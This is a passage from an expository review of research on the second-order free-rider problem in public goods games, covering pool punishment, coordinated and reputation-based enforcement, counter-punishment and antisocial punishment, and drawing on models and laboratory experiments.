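*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared pool punishment with peer punishment in an optional public goods game much like that of Hauert and colleagues. People who stay out of the game earn 1. Pool punishers pay 0.7 in advance, and each offender loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. A peer punisher spends 0.7 to take 0.7 from one offender.

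When everyone joins and contributes, each person earns 2 under peer punishment but only 1.3 under pool punishment. The table shows the share of time each kind of punisher dominates the population when new strategies are very rare and people always copy those who earn more.

| Punishment available | Without second-order punishment | With second-order punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | Pool punishers 14% | Pool punishers 100% |
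| Peer only | Peer punishers 94% | Peer punishers 94% |
| Both | Peer punishers 95%, pool punishers 0.3% | Pool punishers 100% |

A lone pool punisher among peer punishers earns less than they do because it pays the fee for nothing. But peer enforcement occasionally drifts away and collapses, and the population has to start again. Pool punishers eventually take over, and if they also fine non-payers, no other strategy can replace them. Sigmund and colleagues write that "efficiency is traded for stability".

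When people switched to a random strategy about 1% of the time, cooperation under peer punishment broke down and most people stayed out of the game. Pool punishment with fines for non-payers survived much higher rates of random switching.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) reached a similar conclusion without giving people the option to stay out. The players occupy a square grid, as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. Payers and non-payers both contribute to the public good and differ only in that payers lose a fee of 1 and non-payers lose a fine. In one set of simulations, the fine for not paying was half the fine for defecting. When defectors were fined 1.99, the fine for not paying was just below the fee, and payers died out. When defectors were fined 2.01, it was just above the fee, and non-payers died out.

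The fund could cover its costs only if non-payers had died out, but under some conditions it could then do so even when half the population defected. Perc's model imposes the fines however few people pay, even if the fund is in deficit. Perc suggests that loans or lobbying might keep such a fund going. The model explains how a fund can outlast its free riders once it has the power to fine them, but not how a few payers could acquire that power.

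### Pools in the laboratory

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues with 20 groups of five. Players could receive €0.40 for staying out, or join and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among the participants. Before seeing who had contributed, players could pay €0.50 for a "police", and each payment took €1 from every offender. In peer punishment, they decided after seeing the contributions and paid €0.50 to take €1 from each offender. For the first 10 of 25 rounds, only defectors counted as offenders. After that, contributors who did not punish counted too.

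Eight groups had both systems. In the last 10 rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and peer punishment almost disappeared. This matches the model. In the first 10 rounds, however, players used the pool slightly more than peer punishment, the opposite of the model's prediction.

If all five players contributed, each earned €1.05 without police but only €0.55 if everyone also paid for police. A player who stopped paying while the other four continued would save €0.50 but lose €4. Traulsen and colleagues describe the payers as trapping one another. In the six groups that had only the pool, average earnings fell by about a third once non-payers faced fines.

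The experimenters had decided to punish non-payers. Hilbe and colleagues let 125 students, again in groups of five, choose whether to fine non-payers after trying both rules. They also made the police much cheaper by having taxpayers share most of the cost. With fines for non-payers, a lone taxpayer paid €0.55, while each of five paid €0.15. One taxpayer was enough to establish the police, and players knew whether anyone had paid when they decided whether to contribute. In the trial rounds, fining non-payers raised the share of players who contributed from 61% to 97% and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86.

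In ten groups, each player could then choose in every round between a community that fined non-payers and one that did not. At first, most players in eight of the groups chose the one without these fines. Questionnaires suggested that they had hoped everyone would play fair without being policed. The share choosing fines rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five. The other 15 groups each held one majority vote to set the rule for 15 rounds, and 12 of them voted to fine non-payers. The groups that voted earned €0.86 per player per round, compared with €0.64 in the groups where players could move between communities.

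In the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*, Hilbe explains that people often accept rules for themselves if they know the rules apply to everyone. That may explain the result, but the vote also committed players for 15 rounds, which could have made them think further ahead, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Second-order punishment reduced earnings in the first experiment and raised them in the second. The price of the police explains much of this difference. When everyone paid, each player lost €0.50 a round in the first experiment and €0.15 in the second.

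In both experiments the pool could fine every offender. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) gave the pool a limited budget. Groups of four played 15 rounds. In each round, players had 20 tokens for a public good and nine more that they could pay into the pool. The pool took all the tokens of the worst offender, then those of the next worst, until it ran out of tokens to spend. If it held 30 tokens and the worst offender had 24, only six were left to punish anyone else.

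The first experiment, with 172 students, compared four rules. When removing one token cost the pool one token, cooperation was high only if the pool punished non-payers first and then low contributors. With the order reversed, the pool spent its budget on low contributors and had little left for non-payers, so people paid less and the pool became too weak to deter either group. Punishing non-payers first persuaded most people to pay, which left money for punishing low contributors. But players earned no more overall, because they kept paying into the pool even after everyone was contributing fully. In a second experiment, each token paid into the pool removed three. Both orders then produced high cooperation, since the pool had enough money to punish everyone.

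### Who founds the pool, and who controls it

Ozono and colleagues also tried a pool that punished only non-payers. Members supported it generously but contributed little to the public good. A ruler who kept the unspent money would have gained as much from this pool as from the one that produced cooperation. Ozono and colleagues warn that pool punishment could lead to tyranny, and describe an earlier experiment in which one participant acted as leader and controlled the fines. Some leaders punished both kinds of free rider and achieved high cooperation, but others punished only non-payers and profited from it.

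Defectors can also bribe the enforcer not to punish them. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) cites work by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which stronger leaders promoted cooperation in poorer economies without bribery, but reduced contributions when bribery was possible. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) notes that models of corruption have usually assumed corrupt enforcers always take bribes, and studies enforcers who take them only sometimes.

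Peer punishment might check a corrupt enforcer, but pool punishment may suppress it. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishers fine peer punishers for not paying into the fund. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) simulated an institution that penalised people who punished others themselves. Cooperation fell almost to zero, lower than with no institution.

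Starting a pool is a separate problem. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, as in that of Hauert and colleagues, this can happen when most people are staying out of the game. The first pool punisher has no one to play with, so this person pays no fee and earns 1 like everyone else. If a second appears by chance, the two can play together and earn 1.3 each, and others copy them. Again, this cannot happen if the game is compulsory.

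People might instead agree on the rules in advance. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* models groups that first decide how much to punish and then play a public goods game under that rule. Anyone the group selects as a punisher must punish, so the model sidesteps the second-order free-rider problem, as the paper acknowledges. The votes in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues worked because the experimenters collected the taxes and imposed the fines. A group without such an authority would need another way to make the losing side obey the vote.

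### Punishing only when enough others will

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) propose a way for peer punishers to avoid acting alone. In the model, groups of 18 interact for an average of 25 rounds. At the start, members can give up some of their payoff to signal a willingness to punish. Punishers act only if a set number of others have signalled too. If too few have, they defect like everyone else and lose only what they gave up to signal.

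Punishers also lose less as more people take part, because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. Someone who punishes one defector alone loses 1.5 times as much as they would by contributing. When four people punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter of the lone punisher's.

Second-order free riders do not take over in this model. Suppose each punisher acts only if at least three others will, so a group needs four. In a group with exactly four, a punisher who stopped would end the punishment and lose the benefits of cooperation. In a group with more than four, members who leave the punishing to others do better. In a group with fewer, punishers lose by signalling because no punishment follows. These effects balance when punishers make up a certain share of the population. Second-order free riders cooperate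 under threat of punishment but never punish. If they enter this population, they replace the original non-punishers and leave the share of punishers almost unchanged.

Punishers can even spread from very small numbers, but only under favourable conditions. In one example, the benefits of a contribution are four times what the contributor gives up, and group members are slightly related, about as closely as genetic data suggest for hunter-gatherers. Rare punishers can then spread if they need no more than three others to join them before they punish. With a threshold of four punishers in a group of 18, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring. If the benefits are only twice what the contributor gives up, or the members are unrelated, rare punishers fail to spread.

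Under this arrangement, someone could signal a willingness to punish, help trigger the punishment and then leave it to others. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles prevent this by making a signal reduce the signaller's payoff by 1.5 times as much as a contribution would. A promise to confront strikebreakers usually requires far less sacrifice, so workers who relied on promises might end up alone at the factory gate. The damage may be brief, since in later rounds punishers look at how many people actually punished the last defection.

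Agreeing to punish may make punishment more effective as well as spread the burden. *Punishment* reports that, in experiments, punishment promotes cooperation more effectively when people decide on it by consensus.

### Sharing the duty at random

When one punisher is enough, group members still have to settle who it will be. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports an experiment in which groups whose members faced different costs of punishing tacitly left the job to the member with the lowest cost, which is efficient but means that the same person always pays.

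In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) studied a model in which the duty to punish falls on a random share of the cooperators in each group. If at least one cooperator is on duty, every defector pays a fine, and those on duty split a cost equal to the total of the fines. A lone punisher facing four defectors would therefore lose four times as much as each defector.

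In a population where anyone can meet anyone, cooperation takes over if the fine and the chance of being on duty are both large enough and enough people cooperate at the start. In the model, that initial share must always exceed one half, so random duty protects an established norm better than it creates a new one.

Chen and colleagues found that too much punishment could be as harmful as too little among players on a grid. In one comparison, cooperators and defectors coexisted when nobody punished. When every cooperator always punished, they lost so much of their earnings by punishing that defectors won. When each cooperator punished at random half the time, defectors disappeared. Cooperators who weren't punishing at the time kept more of their earnings and displaced most of the defectors, but only when punishers were nearby. Taking turns on a regular schedule also worked. If some cooperators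 always punished and others never did, the two types drifted into separate areas and defectors beat both.

Chen and colleagues assume that every cooperator accepts the duty to punish when it comes. A cooperator who always refused would keep the payoff that others give up to punish, and could spread as non-payers do in a pool without second-order punishment. Refusal would also be harder to detect than an unpaid fee, because a person on duty can refuse to punish only after somebody defects.

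## Reputation: what enforcers may gain

When a cooperator refuses to punish, others may notice and prefer to help, trust or work with someone who did punish. A striker who never confronts a strikebreaker avoids a fight, but other strikers may later refuse to lend them money. If punishers gain enough from being preferred in this way, second-order free riders no longer do better than punishers.

Reputation can support enforcement in two ways. People can punish a defector by refusing to do them favours, which saves the punisher effort. They can also make a sacrifice to punish someone and gain from it, because observers take this as a sign of good character.

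### Refusing favours

Indirect reciprocity means helping others in order to keep a good reputation oneself, which later brings help from third parties. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd connected this kind of helping to a public good. In their model, each of *n* people first decides whether to contribute, at a net cost of *C*. The group then plays a mutual aid game. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give that member a benefit of *b* at a cost of *c*. Another round follows with probability *w*, so the game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average.

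Everyone starts in good standing. Members who do not contribute lose it permanently. Contributors who fail to help a needy person in good standing lose it until they next help someone. Shunners, who enforce the norm, contribute, help people in good standing and refuse everyone else. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone, while defectors do neither. Anyone who intends to help fails with probability *e*, because of illness or accident.

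Cooperators obey the norm and punish nobody, yet they earn less than Shunners because they keep helping people who have fallen into bad standing by mistake. A Shunner saves *c* each time by refusing. Mistakes therefore protect the enforcers here, whereas under peer punishment they gradually reduce the share of punishers. In the mutual aid game, mistakes keep occurring even when everyone contributes to the public good.

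Shunners can also keep out defectors if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*

The left side is what a member gains from mutual aid over the whole game, and a defector gives this up. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, a group of 100 plays an average of 20 rounds, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and people fail to help 5% of the time. The left side is about 17.9, well above the 5 that a member loses by contributing, so the norm holds.

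The condition does not depend on the value of the public good, so the same threat could enforce a custom that harms everyone, as with Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy. Each refusal also leaves the group worse off, since it saves one member 1 and deprives another of 2.

In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the public good but never help anyone. In Fowler's simplified version, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. The objection looks weaker against the full model, where they lose their good standing the first time they refuse to help someone. With the numbers above, they could expect to gain about 2 from mutual aid, while a Shunner could expect about 18. But this assumes everyone knows what everyone else has done, and Panchanathan and Boyd did not analyse what happens when members disagree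 about that.

How shunning begins is harder to explain. Panchanathan and Boyd think that mutual aid probably came first, among people who paid no attention to contributions. A lone Shunner in such a group refuses to help the others because they have not contributed. The others see only a refusal to help people in good standing, so they stop helping the Shunner. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunner loses, although long-lasting mutual aid also makes shunning stable once it is common. Shunners take over only after they pass a threshold share of the population. That share is below one half if the public good is worth more than the contributions to it and the condition above holds. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance or competition between groups might carry a population past the threshold.

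### Refusing help or imposing a fine

In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak asked when a group does better by punishing people with bad reputations than by refusing to help them. In their model, a donor meets a recipient whose reputation is either good or bad. The donor can help, do nothing, or punish, which reduces the donor's payoff by α and the recipient's by β. The group then gives the donor a good or bad reputation according to a norm, which depends on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Three actions and two reputations make six cases, so they checked all 2⁶, or 64, possible norms.

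Donors can sustain cooperation in two ways. In both, they help people with good reputations, but they either refuse to help people with bad reputations or fine them. When the norm is to fine, a donor who does nothing always gets a bad reputation, so failing to punish counts as a violation. When the norm is to refuse help, doing nothing is the punishment, so donors save nothing by second-order free-riding.

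The group sometimes makes mistakes. Let μ be the chance that it gives someone the wrong reputation, and let *q* = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 when reputations are always right and 0 when they are random. Refusing help is evolutionarily stable if

*q* > *c*/*b*

and fining is evolutionarily stable if

*q* > max(*c*, α)/(*b* + β)

A fine adds to what a person loses by having a bad reputation, so it can sustain cooperation when reputations are too unreliable for refusals to work. But people who have a bad reputation by mistake are fined too. The table gives the average combined payoff of donor and recipient per meeting, calculated here from the model. A donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, while a punisher who imposes a fine loses 0.5 and the target loses 2.

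| Wrong reputations | Refusing help | Fining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.06 |
| 30% | Not stable | −0.05 |

If nobody helps or punishes, the payoff is 0. Fining is therefore the best stable arrangement only when between 25% and about 29% of reputations are wrong. If the fine is 2.5 instead of 2, fining is never the best. A group can still get stuck with fining, because fining remains stable even when refusing help would work better. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups with different norms and let people move to the group with higher payoffs, the better norm quickly replaced the other.

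These results assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. In simulations where people formed their own opinions, errors could destroy cooperation unless they compared opinions often enough. Gossip might have prevented the 210 fines in the earlier example, where half the group had not seen Ben fine Anna. But keeping track of reputations takes effort, and a person can leave that work to others too.

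Refusing help also works only on people who need it. A strikebreaker with savings and friends elsewhere may not care whether the neighbours would lend them money. To punish someone like that, the strikers would have to accept some loss themselves.

### Punishing to show that one can be trusted

Costly punishment may benefit the punisher if observers learn something from it. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models punishment by someone the violation did not harm. A Signaller decides whether to punish a selfish act. A Chooser sees the decision and then accepts or rejects the Signaller as a partner, but cannot see whether the Signaller is trustworthy or exploitative. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while exploitative ones do best by cheating.

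Some Signallers lose less by punishing than they would gain from a partnership, while others lose more. Punishing works as a signal only if trustworthy people are more likely to be in the first group. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, people who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or whose boss rewards cooperation, gain by being trustworthy. They also gain more by punishing to protect others, because the victim may return the favour or the boss may reward them. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

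Suppose half of all Signallers are trustworthy, and a Chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to an exploitative one. The low cost of punishing applies to 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people, and all of them punish. The last two rows of the table add a chance to help a stranger, at a cost low enough that 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people help.

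| What the Chooser sees | Trustworthy, out of 100 | Exploitative, out of 100 | Average gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Punished | 40 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Did not punish | 60 | 90 | −0.8 |
| Punished but did not help | 8 | 9 | −0.6 |
| Helped but did not punish | 48 | 9 | 0.5 |

If punishing is the only available signal, the Chooser should accept punishers and reject everyone else. Let *k* be the Chooser's expected loss from exploitative partners divided by the expected gain from trustworthy ones. This kind of signalling is an equilibrium only if the low cost is more than *k* times as common among trustworthy people as among exploitative people, and the high cost is more than 1/*k* times as common among exploitative people as among trustworthy people. In the example, *k* is 2 and these ratios are 4 and 1.5, so both conditions hold. If the two types were equally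 likely to face the low cost, the Chooser would learn nothing from whether someone punishes.

Such signalling doesn't need a metanorm. Choosers prefer punishers because they expect to gain from them, so nobody has to punish a Chooser who picks someone else. But the table also shows that the reward for punishing can disappear once the Chooser can see who helps. Punishing then no longer makes up for not helping, and helpers don't need to punish to be chosen.

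### Testing the signal

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first stage, one player could share money with another, and a bystander could pay to punish a player who kept it all. In the second stage, a new player, the Chooser, decided how much money to send to someone from the first stage. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. Some recipients had been able only to punish, some only to share, and some to do both, with different people. The recipients knew the Chooser would see what they had done.

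| What the recipient could do earlier | Pairs | Comparison | Difference in amount sent | Difference in amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 397 | Punishers and non-punishers | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punish and help | 393 | Punishers and non-punishers | 4 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Punish and help | 393 | Helpers and non-helpers | 37 points | 22 points |
| Help only | 409 | Helpers and non-helpers | 39 points | 25 points |

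When punishing was the only signal, Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. When helping was also possible, punishing earned little extra trust and no longer predicted how much a person would return. People also punished less, 30% of the time instead of 41%, while the chance to punish had no effect on how often they helped. Neighbours and colleagues usually know whether someone is helpful, so the trust gained from punishing there may be closer to 4 percentage points than to 16.

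This pattern helps reconcile earlier experiments. In *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (2006), Barclay had students play public goods games with free riders and then a trust game. Jordan and colleagues note that punishing had little effect on trust in that experiment, where players could see who had been helpful. It had a large effect in Nelissen's *The price you pay* (2008), where players did not have that information.

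Krasnow and colleagues (2016) propose that punishing might instead show that a person will retaliate if wronged. That reputation could also be useful, since it might discourage others from cheating the punisher. But it does not explain the trust-game results, because recipients in that game cannot retaliate. In another experiment, Jordan and colleagues compared the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which a player can reject a low offer at their own expense. Choosers sent punishers 16 points more than non-punishers in the trust game, but only 3 points more in the ultimatum game, where being ready to retaliate would have mattered.

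Observers sometimes reward punishers even when the observers have nothing to gain from a trustworthy partner. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so*, found this in a game where one player decides how much to give another. The signalling model does not predict such gifts, though people may be applying a habit from situations where a punisher would make a good partner.

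### What a bystander loses by not punishing

Reputation can solve the second-order free-rider problem only if people who do not punish lose something. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, found that non-punishers lose rather little. In their experiment with 2,253 people, some bystanders could pay to punish a player who had divided money unfairly, and others could pay to help the victim. Each cent spent took one cent from the offender or gave one to the victim. In some versions, an observer then chose one of two bystanders as a partner for a trust game.

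When two potential partners had spent different amounts on helping, observers chose the one who had spent more 63 times out of 65, compared with only 36 times out of 56 when the difference was in spending on punishing. Observers had good reason to be lenient about punishing, since people who spent nothing on it proved more trustworthy than people who spent nothing on helping.

Batistoni and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of punishers' motives, which may include fairness, spite or a wish to get ahead. They cite evidence that people who punish offenders instead of compensating victims score higher on narcissism and psychopathy. *Within-Individual Associations among Third-Party Intervention Strategies* reports that people who help victims also tend to reward generosity, while people who punish do not. Observers who want a generous partner therefore have reason to be wary of a punisher.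 Batistoni and colleagues add that people may prefer a punisher as a leader when they want someone tough.

About half the observers in the experiment failed at least one question about the rules, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. But the weaker preference for punishers fits the earlier results and suggests that a second-order free rider who is known to be helpful may keep a good reputation.

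### Punishing when nobody is watching

Punishing can improve a person's reputation only if other people find out about it. Yet people also punish strangers anonymously, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people learn to act as if their reputation is always at stake because it usually is. They tested this by varying how useful punishing would have been as a signal if anyone had been watching.

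In four experiments with 6,076 people, participants could pay to punish someone who had refused to share. Nobody who saw their decision could identify or reward them. Of those who could only punish, 32% did so, compared with 27% of those who also had a chance to share money themselves. The offence was the same, but sharing would have been a better way to make a good impression. In separate experiments, people also reported less anger at selfishness when they had a chance to share.

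The drop in punishment appeared mainly among people who misunderstood the game's incentives or did badly on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This fits the idea of a habit that careful thought can override. But people who had just refused to share might also have felt hypocritical about punishing someone else for it. To check, Jordan and Rand invited participants from one experiment back and gave them all a chance to share. Among those who shared this time, the earlier opportunity had still reduced anger, but its effect on punishment was too small to distinguish from chance. The habit may therefore plausibly explain some anonymous punishment, but the 27% who punished anyway may have had other reasons.

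Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tried to reproduce the 2016 result with simulated people run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. All the agents punished until the researchers gave them individual personalities, after which only some did. Even then, Choosers ignored whether a partner had punished until the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was. The table compares this final version with the human results.

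| Average share of the money | People | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |

The researchers added features until the agents behaved like the human participants, so the match is weak evidence for the theory. In one prompt, they also told each agent to describe its approach to trust and fairness before acting, which alone could make the agents that punished return more money. Cross and colleagues then used the agents to make a new prediction. When the agents knew that a future partner would see their decision, 65% punished, compared with 49% when the decision was private. Batistoni and colleagues had already found, in a different game, that people spend more on punishing when someone will see it.

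### Too much punishment

Signalling can also reward punishment that the group does not need. Suppose one member of the group of 21 defects, and being seen to fine the defector is worth 0.3 to each of the others in later dealings. Imposing a fine costs the punisher 0.2, so all twenty would gain by doing it, even if one fine were enough to reform the defector. Nobody would free-ride on enforcement, but the defector would pay twenty fines instead of one. Because the reward depends on what observers believe, people could also gain by punishing someone who had done nothing wrong.

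The experiments partly support this worry, because people punished the same selfish act more often when they had no better way to make a good impression. But competition for partners did not clearly increase punishment. Batistoni and colleagues found that people who knew an observer might choose them spent only about three cents more on punishment than people who knew they would merely be seen, a difference that could be due to chance. Competition did not clearly increase helping either, although earlier experiments had found that people give more when they compete to be chosen. In those experiments, the chosen person was sure to receive extra money, whereas here the observer could choose to send nothing. A larger or more certain prize might therefore lead people to punish more.

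## Do people punish non-punishers or reward punishers?

A metanorm works only if people will punish those who fail to punish, and punishing can improve a reputation only if other people value it. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kiyonari and Barclay, 2008) reports three experiments that looked for both behaviors. Participants played a cooperative game in which they could reward or punish one another, and could also reward or punish others for how they had used these sanctions.

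People supported those who rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them in turn or by punishing those who gave no rewards. But they didn't reward people who had punished defectors or punish people who had left defectors unpunished. They also didn't approve of punishers any more than of non-punishers, even when the non-punishers had clearly been unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. Confusion cannot easily explain this, because similar participants understood second-order sanctions well enough to use them in support of rewards.

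A group could rely on rewards instead, but Oliver pointed out that rewards use more resources than punishments when most people do what is asked of them. People can also start giving rewards for reasons unrelated to the norm. In *Carrots without Bite*, Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2011) let students in groups of five send one another reward tokens that were worth more to the recipient than to the sender. Pairs of students soon began exchanging tokens regularly and largely ignored how their partners behaved in the social dilemma. Cooperation was no better than in a game without rewards. The students faced the second-order free-rider problem again, because refusing to reward a defector would have helped the group but meant giving up a profitable exchange.

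### Revenge against punishers

Most early experiments on punishment hid the punisher's identity. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a second round in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Stoop and colleagues report that players then hardly punished anyone in the first round, and that the group did no better than it would have without punishment.

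Players in Nikiforakis's experiment could take revenge but could not punish non-punishers. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, wanted to know which would have the greater effect if players could do both. Their 120 students at the University of Rennes played 20 periods of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. The researchers varied how many rounds of punishment followed the contributions and what players learned between rounds. Kamei and Putterman (2015), in *In Broad Daylight*, ran a similar experiment with 324 students at Brown University over 15 periods.

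The table gives the average contribution out of 20.

| What players learned about earlier punishment | Rounds of punishment per period | Denant-Boemont and colleagues | Kamei and Putterman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who punished whom | 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 and 14.5 (two versions) |
| Who had punished them | 2 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| Who had punished the other players | 2 | 16.2 | – |
| Who had punished whom | 2 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
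| Who had punished whom, with a record of earlier periods | 2 | – | 18.3 |
| Who had punished whom | 5 | 9.9 | – |

Contributions were lowest in both experiments when players knew only who had punished them and could retaliate immediately. In Rennes, players in this version earned an average of 19.9 tokens per period, about the same as if nobody had contributed or punished. The drop at Brown was smaller and only borderline significant.

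Five rounds of punishment reduced earnings even more. Without punishment, the contributions in that version would have given each player about 26 tokens per period, but the average player lost 41% of their earnings to other people's punishments and also paid to punish others. In one group, a player who had contributed 12 tokens punished a player who had contributed none. The second player retaliated, and the two kept punishing each other through the final round. Punishment rose again in the last round, apparently because some players had waited until nobody could retaliate.

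Denant-Boemont and colleagues found second-order punishment. Players who had punished less than average received more punishment in the next round, even after the researchers controlled for everyone's contributions. When players could see others' punishments, those who had punished less also responded by punishing more in the following round. But the measure counts all punishment a player imposed, on defectors and cooperators alike, so it does not isolate players who failed to punish defectors. The average contribution was also only slightly higher, at 16.2 instead of 15.5, when players could see how others had punished but not who had punished them, and this difference could be due to chance.

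Kamei and Putterman looked for the same behaviour and found little of it. Some non-punishers were fined in the second round, but most of these fines looked like late punishment for a low contribution. The average student punished someone in the first round in only about 8% of periods, so there were probably many chances to fine a non-punisher, at least in groups where somebody had contributed little. It is therefore hard to believe that second-order punishment was rare because the threat of it made everyone punish.

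### What a public record changes

Contributions at Brown were highest, at 18.3, when players could see everyone's punishments and a summary of past periods, even though there was little second-order punishment. They were significantly higher than in the corresponding game with one round.

Kamei and Putterman attribute this mainly to a change in who faced revenge. When players saw only the punishments aimed at themselves, they took at least as much revenge per point of punishment on punishers who had contributed more than they had as on punishers who had not. With the full record, punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher drew about 15 times as much revenge per point as punishing someone who had contributed less. Only 7% of punishments aimed at below-average contributors led to any revenge. There were too few cases to test this contrast reliably, but it is consistent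 with the higher contributions. Kamei and Putterman suggest that the record let players see whom the group thought it was legitimate to punish.

This may also help to explain why full information worked better at Brown than in Rennes. Players at Brown who had full information kept the same label throughout, whereas players in Rennes received new labels every period, so nobody could track anyone's conduct from one period to the next. Labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two experiments also used different prices for punishment, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues had only six groups in each version.

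The timing of retaliation also mattered. In some of Kamei and Putterman's versions, players could retaliate only after the next contributions. Under this rule, players who knew only who had punished them contributed an average of 16.5, compared with 10.3 when they could retaliate immediately. Those who had to wait also saw what their punisher had contributed since, which may have helped, but the delay gave them time to calm down and a chance to contribute more. Feuds may therefore be less destructive where people keep working together between quarrels, as in most workplaces, than in experiments that stop everything until the feud is over.

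Emotion seems to drive much of the retaliation against punishers. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had 336 students at the University of York play either as individuals or in teams of three that discussed each decision in an online chat. Players could retaliate only against those who had punished them. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions among individuals or teams. People who had punished a below-average contributor lost about 1.9 points to retaliation, compared with 2.6 for people who had punished someone else, but the difference was not significant. Two readers independently coded the motives in the team chats, and only suggestions to retaliate for an emotional reason predicted counter-punishment.

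### When punishers attack cooperators

A group may need protection from its punishers as well as from its defectors. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman reanalyzed Fehr and Gächter's 2000 experiment in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* and found that about a third of all punishment in the fixed groups went to whoever had contributed most. In two other experiments at Brown, the share was 18%. More than half of the players who punished a top contributor in the Brown experiments had been punished in the previous period. They did not know who had punished them, but may have guessed that it was high contributors. The punished top contributors then reduced their contributions by about 54 cents for every dollar they lost.

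Such antisocial punishment is more common in some societies than in others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities. Players in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen aimed almost all their punishment at low contributors, while those in cities such as Athens and Muscat also punished high contributors heavily. Antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences and where the rule of law was weaker. Kamei and Putterman conclude that the early experiments, which mostly used students in the United States and western Europe, are a poor guide to how some other populations behave.

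Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman tested whether second-order punishment could restrain people who punish cooperators. In their experiment, 128 students played 18 periods in groups of four. After every third period, players saw a list of how much each player had taken from below-average, average and above-average contributors. They could then spend 25 cents to take a dollar from anyone on the list. In one version, the list covered the player's own group. In the other, it covered all 16 people in the session, without showing who belonged to which group.

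The results were nearly the opposite of a metanorm. In the own-group version, a player who had punished nobody could expect to lose about 32 cents. Every dollar the player had taken from low contributors added about 29 cents to this loss, and every dollar taken from high contributors added about 86 cents. Students therefore punished non-punishers least, punishers of defectors more, and punishers of cooperators most. Much of the punishment for fining low contributors came from low contributors who had been fined.

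The whole-session version was not a fair test of whether people punish second-order free riders. A player who had not punished any low contributors might have ignored them or might have had none in their group, and strangers could not tell which. The own-group version was a fairer test because members had seen one another's contributions in each period.

Second-order punishment discouraged attacks on cooperators. By the last period, nobody in either version punished a top contributor. But it also discouraged people from punishing defectors, so the net effect was small. In the published paper, *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) report that contributions and efficiency rose slightly but not significantly.

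### Bystanders who let an offender off

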